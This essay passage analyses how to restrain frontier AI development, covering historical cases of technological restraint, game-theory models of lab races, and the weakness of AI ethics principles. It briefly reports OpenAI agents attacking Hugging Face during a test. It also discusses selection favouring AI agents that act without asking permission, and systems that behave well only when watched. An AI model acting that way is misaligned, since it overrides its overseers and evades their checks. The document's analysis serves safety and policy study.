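CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool developed in 2012, made it practical to alter human embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. Scientists followed the Asilomar pattern. *Trust in Science* describes how informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines had barred the practice since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty.

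In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. He Jiankui had raised his own money and forged an ethics approval, and several foreign scientists had known of the plan but did not stop it. The work became public because a journalist found the trial's registration and He Jiankui wanted credit for it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

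In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, treats human genetic engineering as a success for restraint. She observes that countries have barely pursued it, without any explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. That is true so far, but the temptation is weaker than it sounds, because any advantage would take decades to appear and parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually have doctors screen their embryos instead. Bans on editing embryos have also stopped most people, but three gene-edited children have been born. That was a serious wrong, but the harm was contained, whereas a single breach involving some other technologies could be a catastrophe.

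### What wider surveys add

Five famous cases are a poor sample, because people remember the dramatic successes and failures. Grace lists many less famous examples. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She also mentions penicillin, which was slow to develop even though nobody was trying to hold it back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces drive technology less strongly than people think.

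AI Impacts went on to study what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three detailed cases:

- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research.
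- Safety rules raised the cost of building American nuclear power plants roughly tenfold. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers also stopped finding cheaper ways to build them.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow such trials.

AI Impacts gives a good reason to doubt that these large sums show much resistance to temptation. It is often unclear who could have collected the benefits. Much of the gain from building more nuclear power plants, for example, would have been better public health, although switching from coal could also have saved the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. Taboos can also be fragile. In the climate case, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo.

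Maas has gathered a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases. They include a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built, and a Soviet precursor of the internet that a committee cancelled. Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because few people hear about weapons that were never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

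The opposite bias is at least as serious. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tells researchers to brainstorm possible cases and then choose a "promising potential example". This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds. Some of Maas's examples may not be restraint. He suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because drivers saw petrol engines as more masculine, but batteries were also heavy and slow to charge. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of technologies that people seriously tried to stop, compiled without knowing how each attempt ended. The count of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest, but it covers only one technology.

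### How AI compares

Four features seem to have helped: few producers, activity that outsiders could see, acceptable substitutes and low military value.

| Case | Few producers? | Visible to outsiders? | Substitutes? | Low military value? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, mostly grant-funded laboratories | Mostly, through publication | Safer versions of many experiments | Not to the Soviet military | Openly working scientists complied |
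| Biological weapons | Fairly few | No | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Disputed | No known attack between states, but a huge secret breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Protection by an ally | No | Nine nuclear states |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes | Nearly 99% phased out |
| Heritable editing | No | Barely | Embryo screening | Mostly | Three known births |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | For some uses | No | Undecided |

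Five cases can't establish how much each feature matters, but visibility looks especially important. Countries limited nuclear weapons despite their enormous military value, while the Soviet Union cheated on a biological weapons treaty that nobody could check. Consistent with this, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other arms control since the Second World War.

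The number of producers is fairly favorable to restraining AI. Frontier models need huge quantities of chips from a very specific supply chain. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, regards this as a significant source of leverage. He also warns that research on better algorithms is hard to restrict. And a trained model is easier to smuggle than plutonium, because a thief only needs to copy a file.

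Data centres are large enough to find, but AI Impacts points out that one training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. For some purposes, such as predicting the weather or reading X-rays, narrow programs that cannot act on their own can substitute for general AI. Carlsmith expects these tools to replace less of what general AI could do than their advocates hope. Armed forces, like companies, want AI because it can help with almost anything.

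Maas identifies other features that made it easier for countries or companies to give up a technology on their own. Some technologies needed many years of work before they earned any money, some belonged to a single institution, and some disgusted the public. AI is profitable at every step, has several owners, and provokes weaker public aversion.

None of these technologies offered gains like AI's, which is the strongest reason to distrust all of them as precedents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that AI poses an extinction risk, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and that limiting it would require economic sacrifice, as environmental rules do. That sacrifice could be far larger than giving up CFCs, and AI companies can collect much of the gain themselves, as the trillion-dollar valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest. Grace replies that an AI likely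 to destroy its makers has no value to them, however much it could earn before then. This is right if the makers believe the danger is real, but a developer who thinks the risk is small will still expect to make a fortune.

No earlier technology could help develop itself. Nuclear weapons can't design better nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated on a treaty gained a limited advantage and its rivals had time to respond. With recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better ones, the cheater's advantage could grow while its rivals were still arguing about the evidence. AI could also leave much less room for failure. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, whereas one powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, a ban as successful as the one on nuclear proliferation would not be good enough, since four countries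 besides the five recognised powers have nuclear weapons today.

But AI could also make restraint easier. Carlsmith thinks AI labour and the technologies it produces may widen the options for restraint, and that direct evidence of danger could change what voters and governments will accept. Inspectors in the 1970s had no comparable help, but they also didn't run the risk that an AI system they relied on would work against them.

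## How competition undermines restraint, and when it does not

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why people who seem to want the same thing can't arrange it.

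Game theory offers two explanations for why labs race, and they call for different remedies. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab does better by racing whatever its rivals do. The other is the assurance game, or stag hunt, in which a lab would rather slow down if its rivals do, and races only because it fears they won't. Hassabis's answer fits an assurance game. However, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by agreeing to a joint pause and then cheating, so we can't tell from public statements which game the companies are in.

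People who write about the AI race often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies that model to the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the model's payoffs, arguing that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Martin also likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, but describes each as unwilling to slow down "without some assurance" that the other won't take advantage, which is closer to an assurance game.

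### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how small the difference between the two games is. Two labs race for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If there is a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each lab loses a further L, whichever lab caused it. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful and 30% if both are fast.

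Suppose that one fast lab alone brings a 15% risk. On average, the labs can expect:

- Both careful: 0.95 × 50 − 0.05L = 47.5 − 0.05L each
- Both fast: 0.70 × 50 − 0.30L = 35 − 0.30L each
- One of each: 0.85 × 80 − 0.15L = 68 − 0.15L for the fast lab, and 0.85 × 20 − 0.15L = 17 − 0.15L for the careful one

A lab with a careful rival does better by going fast if 68 − 0.15L is more than 47.5 − 0.05L, which is true when L is below 205. A lab with a fast rival does better by going fast if 35 − 0.30L is more than 17 − 0.15L, which is true when L is below 120. So if L is below 120, going fast is each lab's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If L is between 120 and 205, each lab wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. If L is above 205, both choose to be careful.

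Now suppose that the risk is 28% when only one lab goes fast. That lab can expect 0.72 × 80 − 0.28L = 57.6 − 0.28L, and its careful rival 14.4 − 0.28L. Going fast against a careful rival is then the better choice only if L is below about 44 (10.1 ÷ 0.23), while going fast against a fast rival is better up to an L of 1,030 (20.6 ÷ 0.02). Between those values, each lab is careful exactly when it expects the other to be.

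With L at 100, the same two labs are in a prisoner's dilemma in one case and an assurance game in the other:

| Outcome for a lab | One fast lab brings 15% risk | One fast lab brings 28% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 53 | 29.6 |
| Both fast | 5 | 5 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 2 | −13.6 |

Whether competition undermines restraint depends on how much of the danger a single careless lab can create. In the assurance game, the first lab to speed up adds 23 percentage points of risk, and the second adds only 2. A lab that breaks a truce therefore greatly increases the risk to itself, but once a rival has broken the truce, holding back barely reduces that risk.

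In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that knows its rival is careful still has reason to go fast, because its payoff is 53 if it goes fast and 42.5 if it is careful. An inspector without enforcement powers could only tell a careful lab that its rival had cheated. An expected penalty of more than 10.5 for going fast would deter cheating, which means a fine of more than 21 if regulators catch half of the cheats.

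In the assurance game, a lab will stay careful without any penalty if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. If p is the probability it assigns to the rival being careful, then care and speed have the same expected payoff when 42.5p − 13.6(1 − p) = 29.6p + 5(1 − p), so care is the better choice when p is above about 59%. In this game, an inspector who could show each lab what the other was doing might be enough to keep both careful.

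### Racing to the precipice

Real labs decide how many precautions to take, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition would push them to cut back. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

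µ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, abandoning every precaution rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.5, it can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the worked example, an L of 100 corresponds to an enmity of one half, because losing is then halfway between winning and disaster.

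Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. The simplest case is when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But 1/n of the time it would have won anyway, and has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Trimming stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the cost:

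s = µ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where skipping precautions helps a team win but makes disaster more likely if it does. When teams don't know their own or their rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level equal to µ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here µ is how much capability matters, relative to skipping precautions, in deciding who wins. Enmity is how much a team minds a rival winning, and at full enmity it minds this as much as a disaster. If the result of the division is 1 or more, teams take every precaution. With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

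Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are, with s = c / (en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows: s equals that lead divided by e. With µ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
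|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. To lower it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, although antitrust law limits how far companies can do this. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field.

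The researchers were surprised to find that information increases the danger. In the model, when µ is 2, two bitter rivals who know nothing about each other's capabilities take no risks, but if they can see each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster is 42%. AI companies today are fairly close to the second case, since they publish test scores with each release and can see how narrow their leads are.

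However, this is a weak argument against letting inspectors into AI companies. Teams in the model choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another. A leader can learn how close the runner-up is, but not that the runner-up has slowed down, which is what an inspector would be there to establish. The model also assumes that only the winner can do harm, but in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any company had won the race.

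### How much competition adds

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split a budget between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Below a critical market size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

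In the worked example, too, racing can be rational even when each lab expects a loss. If L is 200 and a single fast lab brings a 28% risk, two racing labs each expect to lose 25. A lab that turned careful on its own would expect to lose 41.6, because it would face nearly the same danger with much less chance of the prize. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

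According to UChicago Harris, a firm can sometimes benefit by credibly committing to slower and safer work, because its competitors should respond by slowing down as well. The benefit depends on that response. In the assurance game above, the firm gains a lot, since a rival who believes the promise would rather be careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival keeps racing, and the firm that made the promise gets 2 instead of 5. In the game of chicken, the promise encourages the rival to race. The commitment also has to be credible, and AI companies have weakened earlier pledges when they became burdensome.

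In the Chicago model, restricting firms' resources always delays AGI, but when there are only a few firms, it can also leave them less to spend on safety. A cautious public project could help by encouraging private competitors to be careful. The model also suggests a less cynical explanation than David Sacks's for why AI companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want one out of self-interest without hoping to shut out competitors.

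*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Competing labs take 18 months to go from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interests, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%, mainly because safety research would have time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrived.

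Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which these forces can be removed. That share falls to 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% rather than 75%. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research.

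If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, reduces the risk only from 75% to about 54%. September's White House accord also does not slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but leaves each lab with as much to gain from speed as before.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals that haven't agreed to anything.

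### Selection for less constrained AI

In these models, AI is just a product that the labs make. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition also affects what kind of AI survives. Natural selection happens when variants differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates. AI meets all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on the most successful old ones, and drop the rest. If companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, AI systems with fewer constraints will spread, even if nobody decides that they should.

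The speed of this process depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that agents that act without asking permission spread 20% faster in each generation of models than agents that stop to ask. If they start with 1% of the market, they will have half of it after about 25 generations. At two generations a year, that leaves more than a decade to notice and respond. If they spread twice as fast as the agents that ask, they will reach half the market in fewer than seven generations.

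But having fewer constraints may not be an advantage. Farmers have bred cattle to be more docile over thousands of years, and an AI agent that deletes its customer's files will not sell well. Buyers will tend to favour constrained AI when they can see an AI's failures and suffer from them, but they have much less reason to when the harm falls on strangers. Tests can also select for the wrong thing if a system that behaves well only when watched passes as easily as one that always behaves well. Hendrycks himself thinks people can counteract selection by designing AI systems' motivations carefully, constraining what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

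Competition may also select among developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If so, a typical lab's intentions matter less than those of the most reckless lab that can keep up. How many reckless labs can keep up depends on how much skill matters (Armstrong's µ). A careless developer without enough chips or good researchers won't win by skipping tests, although it might if it could steal a leading model.

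### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also reward safety. Anthropic was founded partly on the theory that a company could improve the whole industry by showing that responsible practices were possible. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports on risk can help the public oversee all the companies.

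His main example is hiring. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and once a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This argument contradicts the models' assumption that care makes a lab less likely to win. In the worked example's prisoner's dilemma, a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. If a reputation for safety attracted enough talented staff and customers to bring that below about 68%, care would become each lab's best choice whatever its rival did. A fairly modest commercial reward for safety could therefore end the dilemma without any law.

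The evidence for such a reward is mostly a chief executive's account of his own company's success. The reward plausibly works for some practices. A company can copy a testing method or publish a risk report without falling far behind, and recruits can easily see whether it has done so. But a company that slows down gives up the lead itself. Investors, meanwhile, seem to push companies towards speed. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year.

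Amodei concedes that the strategy has a tension, because a company has more influence over the others when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead is good for safety because the leader can take more precautions. But that model takes capabilities as given and leaves out what rivals do to catch up. By November, Amodei was asking for legal limits on the speed of development, which suggests that he doesn't expect a race to the top to control it.

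### Conditions for cooperation

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated unsafe competition as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought companies more likely to cooperate if:

- they trust others to cooperate
- everyone gains a lot when all cooperate
- a company loses little by cooperating alone
- a company gains little by cheating alone
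- everyone suffers badly if nobody cooperates

These same quantities determined the 59% confidence a lab needed in the assurance game. If other companies agreed to help a careful lab whose rival had cheated, and this reduced its loss from 13.6 to 5, the lab would need only 44% confidence in its rival. Askell and her co-authors recommended that companies correct mistaken beliefs about the race, work together on shared safety problems, open themselves to oversight, and create incentives to follow good standards.

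Most of these measures build trust, which is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that fully trusts its rival to keep an agreement still gains by breaking it. Incentives to follow standards are the exception, because they can reduce what a lab gains by cheating. Trust is also harder to build in a larger group. If a lab is 90% confident that each of five rivals will keep its word, and the rivals act independently, it should put the chance that all five will do so at only 59%.

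Experts appear to think competition is a serious but manageable risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. With no new safeguards, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, competition was not among the five risks that stayed above 10%. Financial losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

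### Whether fear of disaster is enough

If a disaster would ruin everyone, including the winner, competitors might restrain themselves out of fear. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, makes this case with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side gains W if the AI is safe and loses D if it isn't. With a probability p of doom, building it alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when:

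p > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in an assurance game. The post concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement, because neither side would want to break it, and that verification would be the hard part.

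This conclusion assumes, much like the 28% case in the worked example, that one builder is as dangerous as two. If much of the danger comes from racing, because nobody has time to test anything, a lone builder could go more slowly and face less risk, so it would be more tempted to cheat. The conclusion also depends on how much the decision-makers value winning. A reader pointed out that for someone who hopes advanced AI will cure ageing, building it quickly could determine whether they die or live more or less forever. Such a person might accept a risk that the public would not.

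*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the threshold is much higher. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is stable only when the maximum risk of disaster is above about 51.5%, and mutual recklessness remains stable up to about 92%. These thresholds are high because a reckless player loses only its winnings in a disaster, so the risk does little to deter it. A company whose owners can lose only what they invested might be in a similar position.

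*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even the prospect of an enormous disaster would not deter anyone, because all players share the loss and it cancels out when each decides whether to deploy its AI before the others. In the worked example, this is true only for a lab whose rival is already racing. If one fast lab brought the full 30% risk, its careful rival would expect 14 − 0.30L and could get 35 − 0.30L by racing, so it would race however large the loss L was. When both labs are careful, the first to speed up creates the danger itself, so the size of L strongly affects its decision. Fear of disaster is therefore much better at keeping careful labs from racing than at stopping a race that has already begun.

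It therefore matters whether labs can respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium in the strategies the paper mainly studies, where firms respond to current capabilities. If the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

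Two firms that are level with safety research do better by keeping to its pace than by both racing only if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, the hazard has to be at least 10% a year before both prefer to keep to the pace of safety research. Because the firms in the model care only about their own profits, they would knowingly run a 9% annual risk that the public might find intolerable.

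Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals can't see a firm's new model until the firm releases it, the firm can build a large lead before anyone responds. Much of the leading companies' most capable AI is hidden from rivals in this way, since the companies use models internally before releasing them.

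Companies sometimes restrain themselves without waiting for rivals. OpenAI suspended development in July, which a simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict. But its own agents had misbehaved, so much of the embarrassment fell on OpenAI alone, and the suspension ended within weeks. The episode is good evidence that a company will slow down briefly after an accident of its own, but it is little help in judging whether fear of a shared disaster could sustain a longer slowdown.

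*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each decide when to stop for good, and how far they race depends on what they know about each other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop after a limited advance. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind for a long time before its rival responded.

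Doubts about a rival can do more to undermine an agreement to stop than slow news of whether the rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, disaster strikes racing firms after one unit of time on average, and some firms never stop. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has only an 8% chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, the agreement collapses, because each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only if news arrives even faster. Moderately faster inspections could therefore make an agreement between distrustful companies harder to keep.

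## Turning principles into rules that can be tested

In 2017, AI researchers agreed on a principle against racing, under which teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hardly anyone objects to this, but the principle doesn't define corner-cutting or give anyone the job of looking for it. As a result, nobody can use it to show that a company has broken its word, and an inspector sent to reassure rival labs about one another wouldn't know what to check.

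### What the main sets of principles require

The principle on racing is one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles* reproduces in full. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that coordinated them, counts 5,720 signatories. Principle 16, on control, reads "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly. The researchers saw the problem of recursive self-improvement nine years before it became a political issue, but they didn't specify any measures.

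Governments followed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asks those who build or run AI to provide "capacity for human agency and oversight". In 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm, though only "as appropriate" and "as needed". According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse the principles, which are not legally binding.

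A recommendation by UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reaches many more countries, and states apply it "on a voluntary basis". It keeps final responsibility with humans and advises against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI. Where two principles conflict, it leaves the choice between them to an assessment of the context. It also rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, but IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's 193 members include countries known to use AI for that purpose. Those countries could accept the text and continue the surveillance, because they would face no penalty for breaking it.

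*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much more demanding. Its 33 principles attracted more than 900 signatories, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Its sentence on delegating decisions repeats Asilomar's principle 16 almost word for word. But the signatories also want:

- an off-switch on powerful systems
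- no AI designed to improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown
- a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and strong public support
- criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm

In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters published with the declaration, 80% chose humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. This is good evidence that control is popular, but weaker evidence about what voters would give up for it, since the options didn't specify what they would lose by choosing it.

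### Where the agreement was only verbal

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 of these documents. Companies and government agencies had each produced about a fifth of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Human control wasn't among the 11 principles they identified. The nearest was freedom and autonomy, which appeared in 34 documents and covered matters as different as free speech and consent to data collection.

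The documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom or what it applied to, and how to carry it out. Transparency, the most popular principle, could mean publishing source code, explaining how a system uses data, or disclosing investments in AI. Support for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. The disagreement is substantial because an audit lets an outsider look for problems, while a technical solution can leave the company to judge itself.

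The documents also disagreed about who was responsible, naming developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Some goals conflicted too. Collecting larger and more varied data can make a system less biased, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer to which principle should take priority in such cases, or who should enforce any of them.

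So a count of 73 out of 84 measures how many organisations endorse a word. The count also leaves out much of the world, since the sample has no document issued independently by an African or South American country.

### Whether principles change behaviour

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI with medicine because AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They inherit long-standing norms of good practice. Ethics committees and professional boards turn broad principles into decisions about particular cases, and doctors can lose their licence for serious misconduct.

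AI developers have no equivalent of any of these. Their companies' main duty is to shareholders, and a programmer expelled from a professional body can keep working as before. A developer can therefore sign a set of principles without giving anything up, and signing can improve its reputation straight away. Signing can also do harm, because it gives lawmakers a reason to put off regulation.

This is a strong argument against relying on principles alone, but medicine did not always have these protections. Mittelstadt notes that some came only after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and an American law of 1974 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers could also become subject to professional duties and sanctions. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely soon, but within five years the EU had passed an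 AI law with large fines.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment that tested this question directly with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and chose what to do in 11 ethical dilemmas. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals.

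One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who received the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't receive it.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The comparison group read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, so both groups had some moral encouragement. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. Nobody's job was at stake. Several similar experiments in other fields have also found that codes do reduce unethical choices. But Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that, like this experiment, found no discernible effect on unethical behaviour from the mere existence of a code. Codes helped only where organisations made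 them part of their culture and enforced them.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. Perhaps they remembered what cheating had cost the company, about $30 billion by then. But the researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

AI companies have also set up ethics teams and review procedures, which should have more effect than a written code. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition weakens these too. Frimpong calls it "ethics suppression" when oversight formally exists but has little influence on decisions. Reviewers can only advise, deadlines leave them too little time, and responsibility is spread over so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute.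 These problems could arise even in a company that is sincere about its principles.

The explanation is plausible, and the models of racing would predict it, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews, and chose companies partly because they had known controversies. All four faced strong competition, so there was no company facing weaker competition to compare them with. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated it as an example of the same danger, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory. Better evidence would be a record of how often reviewers delayed a release, and whether they did so less often as competition grew.

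### The four parts of an enforceable rule

An enforceable rule needs a trigger, which determines when it applies, and a required action. Someone also has to measure whether the action happened, and a breach needs a consequence. A speed limit has all four, and most AI principles have two at best:

| Provision | Trigger | Required action | Who measures | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Driving on a certain road | Stay below 50 km/h | Police with radar | A fine |
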